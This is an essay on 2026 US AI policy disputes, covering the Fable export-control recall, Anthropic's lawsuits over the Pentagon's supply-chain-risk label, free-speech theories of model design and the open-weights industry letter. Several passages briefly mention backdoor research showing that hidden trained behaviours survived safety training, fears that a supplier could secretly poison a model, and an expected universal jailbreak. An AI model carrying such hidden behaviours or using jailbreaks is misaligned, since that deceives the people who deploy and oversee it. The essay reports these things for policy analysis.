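Many AI safety researchers want the government to be able to stop dangerous releases, and SB 1047 would have forbidden those that posed an unreasonable risk. Anthropic wants this too. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that two days before the letter arrived, Dario Amodei had called for mandatory outside testing of models' abilities in hacking, biological weapons and automated research, and of the risk of people losing control of the models. He wanted the government to be able to block models that failed, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions" (quoted by Rozenshtein).

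The June order used the government's export control power without setting a standard that Anthropic could meet, and the company said the letter gave no details of the government's concern. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an article in the AI politics newsletter Transformer, described the result as a licensing regime, "but it's not the one anyone asked for". In Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, a contributor who had supported every serious attempt at reviewable oversight of AI called export control the fastest and "least answerable" instrument the administration had.

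The administration had some excuse. Officials had asked Anthropic to hold the models back before issuing the order, and Congress had passed no law for this purpose. If they sincerely believed that hundreds of millions of people had access to a cyber weapon, they could not wait for a perfect investigation. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour, and a quick way to stop a model would then be valuable. But anyone could have checked the claim about Fable by giving the same task to an older model, and Anthropic says it had done so by the evening of the order. An emergency power that required this comparison within a day or two, and expired unless officials published their reasons, would have reduced safety very little.

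Free-market libertarians objected to the government's power as well as to the process. R Street argued that all software has flaws that need patching, and asked whether the government now had a kill switch for American AI companies that it could use whenever someone reported a flaw. By contrast, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argued that export controls cannot stop the spread of advanced AI and that the United States should regulate it at home. EFF takes a middle position, accepting that the cybersecurity risks are real and may eventually justify limited rules, provided the rules are rational and apply to everyone.

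EFF, free-market libertarians, security executives and people who favour AI oversight all opposed the order. A similar alliance, including civil liberties groups and software companies, had opposed the encryption rules and wanted them gone. This time, a large part of the alliance wanted a better version of the rule instead.

### Source code, weights and hosted access

EFF titled the constitutional part of its argument "Decades Later, Code Is Still Speech". The argument draws directly on the 1990s, when EFF backed Bernstein's case against limits on encryption. EFF now argues that limits on access to AI models raise the same concerns. Tech Policy Press draws nearly the opposite lesson from that decade, arguing that the debates after the encryption lawsuits established that governments can control intangible code. Which of them is right depends on what a developer gives people.

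Published source code has the best protection. A researcher who posts the program used to train a model is in much the same position as Bernstein. The Sixth Circuit's rule would cover the program automatically, while the Third Circuit's would require the researcher to show that people use it to exchange ideas. That should be easy for academic work and harder for a script whose only use is to attack a server. The export regulations also exclude software that is already widely available, an exception that Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* traces to the First Amendment's protection of access to information. The June order does not change any of this.

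Model weights are a harder case because nobody can read them as a cryptographer reads Snuffle, so they resemble object code more than source code. A publisher could reply that researchers study and modify weights and learn from each other by sharing them, which fits *Corley*'s view that programmers can communicate with each other through code. But *Corley* also let Congress restrict a program because of what it could do. A rule limited to weights that give people serious help with a biological weapon would have a fair chance of surviving, at least under intermediate scrutiny.

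Export law fits a model's weights better than any other part of it because, as Rozenshtein says, the weights are the technology itself. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that restricted exports of the most advanced closed weights but not of published ones. The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule. To control open weights, the government would have to act before a developer released them, because after release "developers lose control", as Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. That would mean requiring a licence to publish, the kind of requirement that Bernstein went to court to stop.

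The government's best precedent comes from an earlier stage of the dispute over printed guns. In September 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused to suspend the State Department's export controls on the gun files while the case continued (Davis 2016). According to Midpage, a legal research service, the court reasoned that the publishers were suffering irreparable harm, but that the public interest outweighed it because no later ruling could retrieve the files once they had spread around the world. The court left open whether the licence requirement was constitutional. Its reasoning applies at least as well to the weights of a dangerous model. But controls can come too late, and the publishers had already put their files online in 2012 and 2013.

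The June order concerned hosted access, in which a customer sends a question over the internet and gets an answer back. The customer never receives Anthropic's secret source code or weights. *Bernstein* and *Junger* are therefore weak precedents for challenging the order, because both plaintiffs wanted to publish code. EFF's claim that freedom of expression requires access to such tools is a better argument. It concerns what users may read and write with a model, and it would hold even if code were not speech.

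Anthropic's customers objected more simply that the government had misread its own statute. The law restricts exports, and it treats the "release" of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. In a 2016 rule, the Commerce Department's export bureau explained that potential access alone is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Mayer Brown found three advisory opinions from the bureau, issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that said using software remotely is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have had little purpose if Commerce already had that power.

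Commerce could answer that a model is different because of distillation. By training its own model on enough of another model's answers, a rival can copy part of that model's ability without seeing the weights. *Harvard Law Review* replies that engineers can also work backwards from object code to source code, with difficulty, yet the regulations don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. This is a good answer on the text of the rules but less satisfying as policy, because distillation works well enough that American laboratories constantly complain about it.

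Another theory would treat some of the models' answers as exports. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use controlled items, so working instructions for a cyber weapon might qualify even if a chatbot wrote them. Rozenshtein thinks this is arguable. But this theory would cover only dangerous answers, while the letter required a licence for the models themselves, whatever a customer asked for.

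Hosted access is nevertheless the easiest of the three to control in practice. Commerce could never have recalled Snuffle from everyone who had a copy, but Anthropic disabled both models within hours. Companies with so much to lose may comply before a court decides whether an order is lawful. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that on 26 June, with the controls on Fable still in force, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. The three opinions that remote access is not an export were still on the bureau's website.

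## Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon

When the Commerce Department's letter arrived in June 2026, Anthropic had been in court against the Pentagon for three months. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon responded by naming Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which no administration had done to an American company before. EFF and several free-market groups defended Anthropic, although most of them doubt its warnings about AI. Opponents of regulation could use one of these groups' arguments against the safety laws that Anthropic wants.

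### How the dispute began

American military and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of what followed. Anthropic received clearance for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

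That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace these terms with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Dario Amodei gave up most of the restrictions and kept those two. He argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth threatened to either declare it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. The threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to the armed forces and the other as indispensable to them. Amodei announced on 26 February that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

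The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon relied on two statutes with similar wording, and Congress gave their review to different courts. Anthropic therefore had to sue twice.

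| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the risk comes from | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Early ruling | 26 March: judge suspends the designation | 8 April: court refuses to suspend it |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
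| In force in November 2026 | No | Yes |

In San Francisco, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. She held that the government had punished the company for its speech and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that Anthropic did not meet the first statute's definition of a supply chain risk, and that Hegseth had no authority to order private companies to boycott it.

By then, the government could no longer support its technical case. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, had warned in a four-page memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly poison a future version, while conceding that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

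The fear of poisoned models is reasonable. In 2024 Anthropic's researchers reported that hidden behaviours they had deliberately trained into models survived safety training. But any supplier could train in such behaviours, so the fear justifies testing every supplier's models. To exclude only Anthropic, the Pentagon needed a specific reason to distrust it. Its best reason was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

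The D.C. Circuit required much less of the government. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. Katsas read the second statute to cover anyone who might "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function. He wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He accepted that Anthropic has no remote switch, but reasoned that it shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use models "trapped in amber".

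At the hearing in May, both judges had raised a point that AI safety researchers often make. Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She noted that "manipulate" appears alongside words such as "sabotage", and concluded that it means deliberate subversion, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Her reading is better because every AI developer shapes its models in training and nearly all forbid some uses, so the majority's definition could cover the whole industry. Anthropic argues in its petition for a rehearing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon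 Label* (2026) reports.

Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute, so the two decisions can both stand for now. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted on 20 November that it probably would, because the full court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

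### Design as expression, and punishment for speech

FIRE, EFF, the Cato Institute, Chamber of Progress and the First Amendment Lawyers Association filed versions of the most important outside brief in both courts. The version they filed with Lin in June, *Brief of Amici Curiae FIRE et al.* (2026), presents two theories of how the Pentagon violated the First Amendment.

FIRE and its allies first argue that a model's design is expression. Anthropic's staff choose what Claude learns from and write a "constitution", a statement of principles that the model learns to use to judge and revise its own answers. FIRE and its allies compare these decisions to editing. They rely on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated social media companies' selection and arrangement of posts as protected expression. If Claude's safeguards are editorial choices too, then a demand to remove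 them compels Anthropic to express something it does not believe. The government would then have to pass strict scrutiny, which means showing that its demand is narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest.

The second theory is that officials retaliated against Anthropic for Amodei's public statements about surveillance and autonomous weapons. The First Amendment plainly protects those statements, so the theory works even if nothing about Claude is speech.

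Lin accepted the second theory. She applied the usual test, under which the plaintiff must show that it engaged in protected activity, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from continuing, and that the activity was a substantial motive for the response. The government must then show that it would have done the same anyway. The government argued that Anthropic would have posed the same risk if it had refused the contract quietly. Lin answered that the restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone raising a supply chain concern. Michael had also written in his memo that the risk grew when Anthropic began behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, the day after the designation, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

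In a footnote, Lin declined to decide whether the government had discriminated against Anthropic's speech because of its content or viewpoint. EFF's *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) acknowledges that she therefore left open whether a company's choices about how people may use its technology are themselves protected speech.

The D.C. Circuit rejected the retaliation claim a month later. It agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy, but held that the Pentagon had acted because of the company's "refusal to assent to a contract term that the Department deemed essential". The timing fits either explanation, because Amodei refused the term and criticised it in the same public statement. The memo is stronger evidence of retaliation, because it lists hostile publicity among the sources of the risk, which a department that cared only about the contract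 would have had little reason to do.

The September ruling makes the first theory, that refusing to change Claude is itself expression, more useful to Anthropic's defenders. On that theory, punishing the refusal punishes speech, and the distinction the D.C. Circuit drew no longer helps the government. But the theory fits the facts poorly. The two restrictions were terms in a contract, and Lin found that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them on the military's copies of Claude. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to change the contract, not to retrain the model. EFF (2026) nevertheless described the demand in March as one to "rewrite its code".

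The law professor Michael Dorf made a related objection in *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026). He called Anthropic's position principled, "even noble", but wrote that "the refusal itself is not speech". The First Amendment protects a company's explanation of why it forbids some uses of its product, but not the refusal to allow them. Dorf allowed an exception if the government was demanding custom-made expression. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not require a designer to create wedding websites for same-sex couples. *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* (Özden 2026) applies that case to the constitution Anthropic writes for Claude, without endorsing the Court's decision. The argument would be strong if the Pentagon ordered Anthropic to train a model on different values. Hegseth said he wanted a "more patriotic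 service", but he proposed to get it from another supplier.

*Moody* also supports FIRE and its allies less firmly than they suggest. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, wrote separately that the First Amendment analysis might differ if a platform handed its decisions to an AI that nobody fully directs. Their own example weakens their theory too. They imagine Claude picking targets, choosing weapons and launching missiles with no human involved. Launching a missile is not expression, even if software composes the command, though a country might have excellent reasons to forbid autonomous launches.

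FIRE and its allies argue from editorial judgement, a doctrine that courts developed in cases about newspapers and have since extended to social media. They do not cite *Bernstein*, *Junger* or *Reno*. The connection to the 1990s is in the people and organisations involved, and in their subject.

### Why sceptics of AI risk defended Anthropic

EFF took part mainly because of surveillance. It has opposed government eavesdropping since before the Clipper Chip, and it agreed with Amodei that the law has fallen behind. The Pentagon buys Americans' location, browsing and social media data from commercial brokers. In its March post, EFF explained how AI could combine such records to infer that someone belongs to a particular mosque, or to identify a person who posts anonymously. This argument doesn't depend on AI posing a significant risk of human extinction.

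EFF supported Anthropic but wrote that it was not "a morally unimpeachable company" and might permit some surveillance under other conditions. The case also revealed that Americans' privacy depended on a private negotiation between generals and executives. EFF objected to this and wants Congress to write the limits into law.

Eric Hughes shared this distrust of companies, but he wanted to protect privacy by giving code away. Anthropic tried to limit the state by keeping some control over how a customer uses its software, whereas the open-source tradition rejects licences that forbid particular uses. If Claude's weights had been public under an open-source licence, the Pentagon could have used the model for surveillance without anyone's permission.

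Free-market groups had a different reason. The Cato Institute objected that the government had not only ended its own contracts but also barred other companies from working with Anthropic. Libertarians generally think a buyer may walk away from a deal but may not use government power to ruin a seller who declines it. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation called the designation government overreach and warned of its effect on markets (TPAF, 2026). Cato and Chamber of Progress also have a long-standing interest in precedents that make technology harder to regulate, and a ruling based on the first theory would set a major one.

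The ACLU filed separately with the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. In their *Unopposed Motion for Leave to File Brief as Amici Curiae* (2026), the two groups asked the D.C. Circuit for permission to file a brief supporting Anthropic's request to suspend the designation. Two of the ACLU's lawyers on the brief, Ashley Gorski and Patrick Toomey, had earlier gone to court to fight the National Security Agency's surveillance of internet traffic.

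Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told Lin in a brief that the punishment would "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understand how AI could go catastrophically wrong. She cited the brief as evidence that the government's actions would deter others from speaking. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a similar one in Washington. OpenAI had announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's expulsion, so some of the signers were arguing against their employer's commercial advantage. Their brief is the closest thing in the case to a statement from AI safety researchers. In it, they defend their freedom to warn people but don't ask the courts to treat a model as speech.

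### Officials and accelerationists

Administration officials attacked Anthropic's ideas as well as its contract. Trump called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Hegseth wrote of "defective altruism", a play on effective altruism, and accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Michael called Amodei a liar with "a God-complex". Hegseth's phrase resembles the mockery of effective altruists that e/acc's founders had been posting since 2022. Some of the administration's AI advisers came from e/acc circles, but Hegseth could easily have picked up the insult elsewhere. His complaint was also about military authority, which e/acc's founding notes do not cover.

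The complaint has some force. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a restriction. No commander wants to phone a supplier during an attack. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, made the most careful version of the government's case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He conceded that national security must not end judicial review and that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from someone else. Lin said the Pentagon was free to do so, and Amodei had offered to help with the change.

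People who want AI to advance quickly mostly took Anthropic's side in court. Thayer's was the only brief for the government. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief for Anthropic from the Institute for Progress, Roots of Progress, the Foundation for American Innovation and Dean Ball, who had opposed SB 1047. They asked to file it less than an hour and a half after Anthropic's emergency motion. CCIA and other trade groups, which usually want less regulation of AI, also filed in support of Anthropic. These groups favour rapid progress without necessarily sharing e/acc's philosophy, and they feared that officials who could do this to Anthropic could do it to any company. Adam Thierer reacted the same way to the June export controls, according to R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad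 hoc' AI regulation*.

### What safety laws would lose if design were speech

AI safety researchers have reason to welcome the retaliation theory but to be nervous about the compelled-speech theory. FIRE and its allies wrote that the government can no more force a model to run without safeguards than it can force newspapers to print or censor articles. If the comparison holds, the government could not easily order a developer to make its model refuse a request, just as it may not order a newspaper to leave an article out.

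Salib, a law professor, argues that safety laws will inevitably limit what AI systems may "say". If those outputs were protected speech, the laws would face the most demanding constitutional tests. Some would pass those tests, but the ones most likely to prevent a catastrophe would have difficulty passing.

Whether an AI law would survive a free-speech challenge depends heavily on the kind of law it is. A law requiring models to refuse to give instructions for making a nerve agent would have a good chance even under strict scrutiny, because the state's interest is obvious and the rule is narrow. A release ban like the one in SB 1047 would have more difficulty, because its supporters would have to prove that a harm nobody had yet seen justified stopping a publication in advance. Rules about protecting weights from theft or isolating tests would probably survive, since they do not depend on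 what a model expresses.

Disclosure laws are also vulnerable to legal challenge, which is more surprising because courts are usually lenient toward laws that make a business state plain facts about its product, while applying strict scrutiny to most other compelled speech. In *X.AI v. Bonta*, xAI is challenging AB 2013, California's law on disclosing training data. Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law in March 2026. But according to LawAI, he reviewed it more strictly than courts traditionally have, and warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later. SB 53, the mildest safety law in the country, consists largely of disclosure duties, so a broad victory for xAI on appeal could weaken it too.

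FIRE and its allies cite *X.AI v. Bonta* as a case in which a court applied First Amendment scrutiny to an AI company's claims. The court did apply it, but to statements xAI would have to write about its data. Written statements are clearly speech, so the case does little to establish that the design of a model is speech too.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* casts doubt on the claim that AI output is protected speech. Megan Garcia sued the maker of a chatbot after her 14-year-old son, who had grown deeply attached to it, killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the case continue, writing that the company had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM" are speech, but she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026,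 so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues against that position because, if a model's output is not free expression, the government could dictate what the model must and must not output. The Pentagon dispute makes this fear reasonable. An administration that punishes a supplier for lacking patriotism might also want chatbots to give patriotic answers about an election. A rule that left AI output unprotected would help would-be censors as much as safety regulators.

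Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, takes a middle position. Reason (2026) quotes his objection that if the First Amendment covered everything AI does, regulating large parts of the economy would become impossible. He accepts that it will often protect AI output, on the grounds that listeners have a right to hear it, but he thinks the output in the Pentagon's case served mostly as conduct. The same article quotes the legal scholar Jess Miers, who considers the choice of training data an editorial decision in itself.

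Rozenshtein's approach distinguishes between laws more sensibly. A law against chatbots criticising the president would violate readers' rights, regardless of who trained the model or how, but a law against software that hacks into hospitals or fires weapons would not, because those actions have no reader or listener. Requests for dangerous information, such as the recipe for a pathogen, remain hard cases because the reader has a claim to receive it. Courts would at least weigh that claim against the danger of the particular information, without having to treat every safeguard as editorial speech.

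Although Rozenshtein objected to the broad theory, he opposed the designation and filed briefs supporting Anthropic. Anthropic did not make the compelled-speech argument that Özden and Dorf describe. A ruling that a model's design is protected expression could make it harder to defend the federal safety law that Anthropic wants. Anthropic may have left the argument to others for that reason, or out of caution about an untested claim.

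## Open-weight models and the July 2026 industry letter

Anthropic could bargain with the Pentagon over the uses of Claude because it had never published the model's weights. Officials in Washington discussed restrictions in July 2026, after a Chinese company released a model that came close to the best American ones and promised to publish its weights. American technology companies answered with an open letter defending open weights. More than 200 organisations signed it within ten days, but Anthropic did not. The signatories drew heavily on the history of open-source software, which began as a revolt against companies that kept their code secret.

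### From free software to "open source"

*Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2025) recounts that programmers in the 1950s usually had the source code of the programs they used and improved it together. By the early 1980s, companies were withholding source code. Richard Stallman, a programmer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AI laboratory, had altered a printer's software so that it warned people about paper jams. He couldn't do the same for its replacement because Xerox would not release the code.

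In 1983 Stallman announced a free operating system called GNU. He defined free software as software that users may run for any purpose, study, change, and pass on with or without changes. Under his General Public License, anyone who distributes a changed version must give its users the same freedoms. This requirement is a condition of a copyright licence, so enforcing it depends on the courts.

Eric Raymond, a programmer with libertarian politics, defended the same practices because he thought they produced better software. In his 1997 essay "The Cathedral and the Bazaar", he compared programs that a small group builds in private with Linux, whose many contributors worked in public. He argued that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", because people notice different things and a fault that baffles the author will be obvious to somebody else. Raymond described the Linux world as a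 "self-correcting spontaneous order". More had also included spontaneous order in the Extropian principles, but Raymond could have found the idea in Hayek instead.

The name "open source" has a closer connection to that circle. In January 1998 Netscape, Marc Andreessen's old company, announced that it would publish its browser's source code, partly because Raymond's essay had persuaded its managers. Less than two weeks later Raymond and others met in Palo Alto to make use of the publicity, and Christine Peterson suggested the term. She and Eric Drexler of the Extropians list had co-founded the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology. The group wanted a name that would not put off businesses. Paris and colleagues explain that free software puts users' freedom ahead of corporate interests, while open source promotes practices that can also make money.

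Raymond's rule depends on people reading the code. A flaw called Heartbleed was in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, for about two years before anyone reported it in 2014. But in 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking half a second too long, and traced the delay to a back door that someone had hidden in a compression program. He could do this because the software was public.

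### How weights differ from source code

A programmer can read source code and see what each line does, but a model's weights are billions or trillions of numbers. Nobody can tell by reading them whether the model could explain how to attack a power station or has a hidden behavior that its trainers put there. Outsiders can learn a lot by running the model on many inputs, measuring what happens inside it and retraining parts of it, but they can miss things they don't think to test for. Paris and colleagues add that weights without training data and documentation don't give people the full freedom to study a system, and that very few could afford to rebuild a leading model even if they had everything.

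Open-weight models are also harder to patch. OpenSSL's maintainers fixed Heartbleed by changing a few lines of code, and website owners had good reason to install the new version because the flaw endangered their own sites. A model has no faulty line to correct, so its developer has to train it further and publish new weights. The more serious difficulty is that the users whose copies most need the patch don't want it. Raymond could assume that users wanted bugs fixed, but a safeguard against helping with cyberattacks protects the victim, so an attacker will keep the old version or remove the safeguard.

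Nobody can take back either kind of release. Old copies of OpenSSL still circulate, but they mostly endanger whoever runs them, whereas an old model that is good at hacking endangers other people. That danger should shrink as defenders repair the flaws the model can find. Instructions for making a biological virus would stay useful for much longer, because protecting people against a virus takes longer than patching software.

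### Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. It seemed to rival the best American systems at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Customers could use it online immediately, and Moonshot promised to publish the weights by 27 July.

The American government objected mainly to how Moonshot had made Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, accused the company of copying an American model through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger one's answers and can replace a lot of expensive computing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the copying theft and raised the possibility of sanctions. Moonshot had supposedly copied Anthropic's Fable 5, which had been on sale for a total of only about 18 days when Kimi K3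 appeared. Fable therefore probably didn't shape most of Kimi K3's training, but Moonshot could have used it in the last stages, or used older Claude models.

Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, was certain that the administration would add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that Americans may not supply without a licence. He also reported that Beijing was considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models. The US government was therefore thinking about stopping Americans from using models that Beijing might not let out of China.

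OpenAI and Anthropic had both warned about open models by then. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that David Sacks and other critics thought the extra scrutiny the two companies wanted could lead to regulatory capture. Stout's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argued from a free-market perspective that the dispute was less about what AI can do than about who may build, copy and distribute it.

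### The letter and its signatories

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, shared the letter on 24 July in his first post on X. About 25 companies had signed that day (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*). The list roughly doubled within a day and reached 77 names by 28 July (ComplexDiscovery, *Open Weights, Open Questions*). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 names on 2 August and credited Microsoft with organising the letter. Google and OpenAI signed during the first weekend, and Amazon signed between 28 July and 2 August.

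Microsoft's letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), begins with the "early open-source software pioneers" of the 1980s, who rejected the belief that software would advance only if companies kept tight control of their code. The term "open source" did not exist in the 1980s, and Stallman has always refused to use it for his own work because it leaves out freedom. Microsoft's role is more surprising, because in 1998 Raymond published leaked memos in which the company treated Linux as a serious threat, and in 2001 its chief executive, Steve Ballmer, called Linux "a cancer". Microsoft now relies on open-source software, which lends some support to the letter's account of how badly companies once misjudged it.

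Much of the economic argument for open-source code also applies to open weights. The signatories write that open weights let a hospital or a start-up build on an advanced model without training one, adapt it to the job, keep control of its data and avoid dependence on one supplier. To get these benefits, an organisation needs to be able to run and change the model, but it doesn't need to understand it. The security argument is weaker. The signatories cite open-source software as proof that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity", but that security depends on people being able to find faults by reading the code and on users wanting the repairs.

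The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of similar ability. They also want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which is close to what EFF asked of California's legislators. They discuss only cybersecurity and do not mention biological weapons, against which comparable tools may not help defenders.

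The passage on distillation surprised Willison. The companies call distillation a widely used technique and place it in the open-source tradition of building on other people's work. They accept that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" are a legitimate concern, and want targeted legal and commercial rules for them. They don't explain how to tell unlawful extraction from ordinary use, although this was the point in dispute between Moonshot and the White House. OpenAI signed even though it had been warning Washington about distillation.

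The companies explicitly drew an analogy with open source, so that movement certainly influenced them. But they did not adopt Barlow's view of government. They asked for public investment in datasets and testing tools and for wider access to computing power, and never suggested that states are powerless to stop software from spreading. Praise of openness is also compatible with much less liberal politics. The day after Kimi K3 appeared, President Xi Jinping called for "a symphony of global cooperation" in AI at an appearance in Shanghai, as Lichtenberg reported, and urged countries to oppose stretching the idea of national security.

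Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* observed that a company's business helps predict its position. Every additional model can increase demand for Nvidia's chips, and cloud companies earn money by running models that others paid to train. DoorDash, another signatory, was already using Chinese open-weight models. Google and OpenAI mostly sell closed models, so their signatures are harder to explain by direct profit, though both were criticised when they were missing from the first list. These interests don't make the letter's arguments wrong, but they do mean that the 235 signatures are not all independent judgements about safety.

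Some of the signatories' staff were more worried. On 28 July, AI company employees published an appeal for an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. Willison counted 1,324 names by 2 August, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Signing the appeal is consistent with supporting open weights, but publishing the strongest models would make any agreed pace much harder to keep.

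### Amodei's reply

In a statement that Anthropic published on 27 July, Dario Amodei answered that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and that those without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He fears most that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for conquest or repression. He considers it irrelevant whether such a government publishes its models, since the most dangerous one might be a secret model for the Chinese army. He also fears that people will misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will have serious alignment problems. He thinks open weights may increase these risks because developers can neither monitor nor withdraw them. But he argues that banning American businesses from using them would not help, because the attackers are unlikely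 to be legitimate American businesses.

Amodei proposed three measures instead. He wanted the United States to stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to act against smuggling. It should also crack down on "industrial-scale distillation", which lets Chinese companies build better models than their chips would otherwise allow. Finally, every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should have to pass safety tests before release, with less capable models exempt. The testing would have to be global to be effective, and he thought even China might cooperate because it also has reason to fear biological weapons.

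He agreed with the letter about access, competition and customers' control, but rejected its claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and its assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He argued that a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while vaccines and other defences take years. He wanted tests to settle the question.

Techdirt founder Mike Masnick read this as an indirect ban. In Techdirt (2026) he summarised Amodei's position as opposing a ban on open-weight models while banning "all the conditions that make quality open weight models possible". He regards distillation as a form of learning, like reading, and finds it strange that companies that trained on everything they could find complain about it. Anthropic had paid a large settlement to authors over a library of pirated books.

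Masnick's strongest objection is that testing would catch a dangerous model however it was made, so acting against distillation adds nothing to safety and only protects Anthropic from cheaper rivals. This answers Amodei's fear of misuse but not his fear of authoritarian governments, because the Chinese army would not submit a secret model for testing, and a limit on distillation might slow the army down. Anthropic does have a financial interest, though that doesn't make its safety case wrong. The Next Web points out that it is the only company in the argument with "a direct commercial injury".

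Masnick also fears that mandatory testing would turn into expensive box-ticking that only large companies can manage. The exemption for weaker models removes much of this problem, but open models near the frontier would still face a harder one. As under SB 1047, a closed developer could pass by adding filters, while an open model would have to be safe without them. Supporters of testing can defend that result, but it isn't neutral between open and closed models.

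Dries Buytaert, creator of the open-source publishing system Drupal and a firm supporter of open weights, describes the disagreement fairly in *Responsibility follows control*. In his account, both sides accept that open weights can create risk. They differ over how serious that risk must be before anyone limits what developers may publish, and over whether such limits would make people safer or chiefly give the biggest laboratories more power.

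### How far open models lag behind

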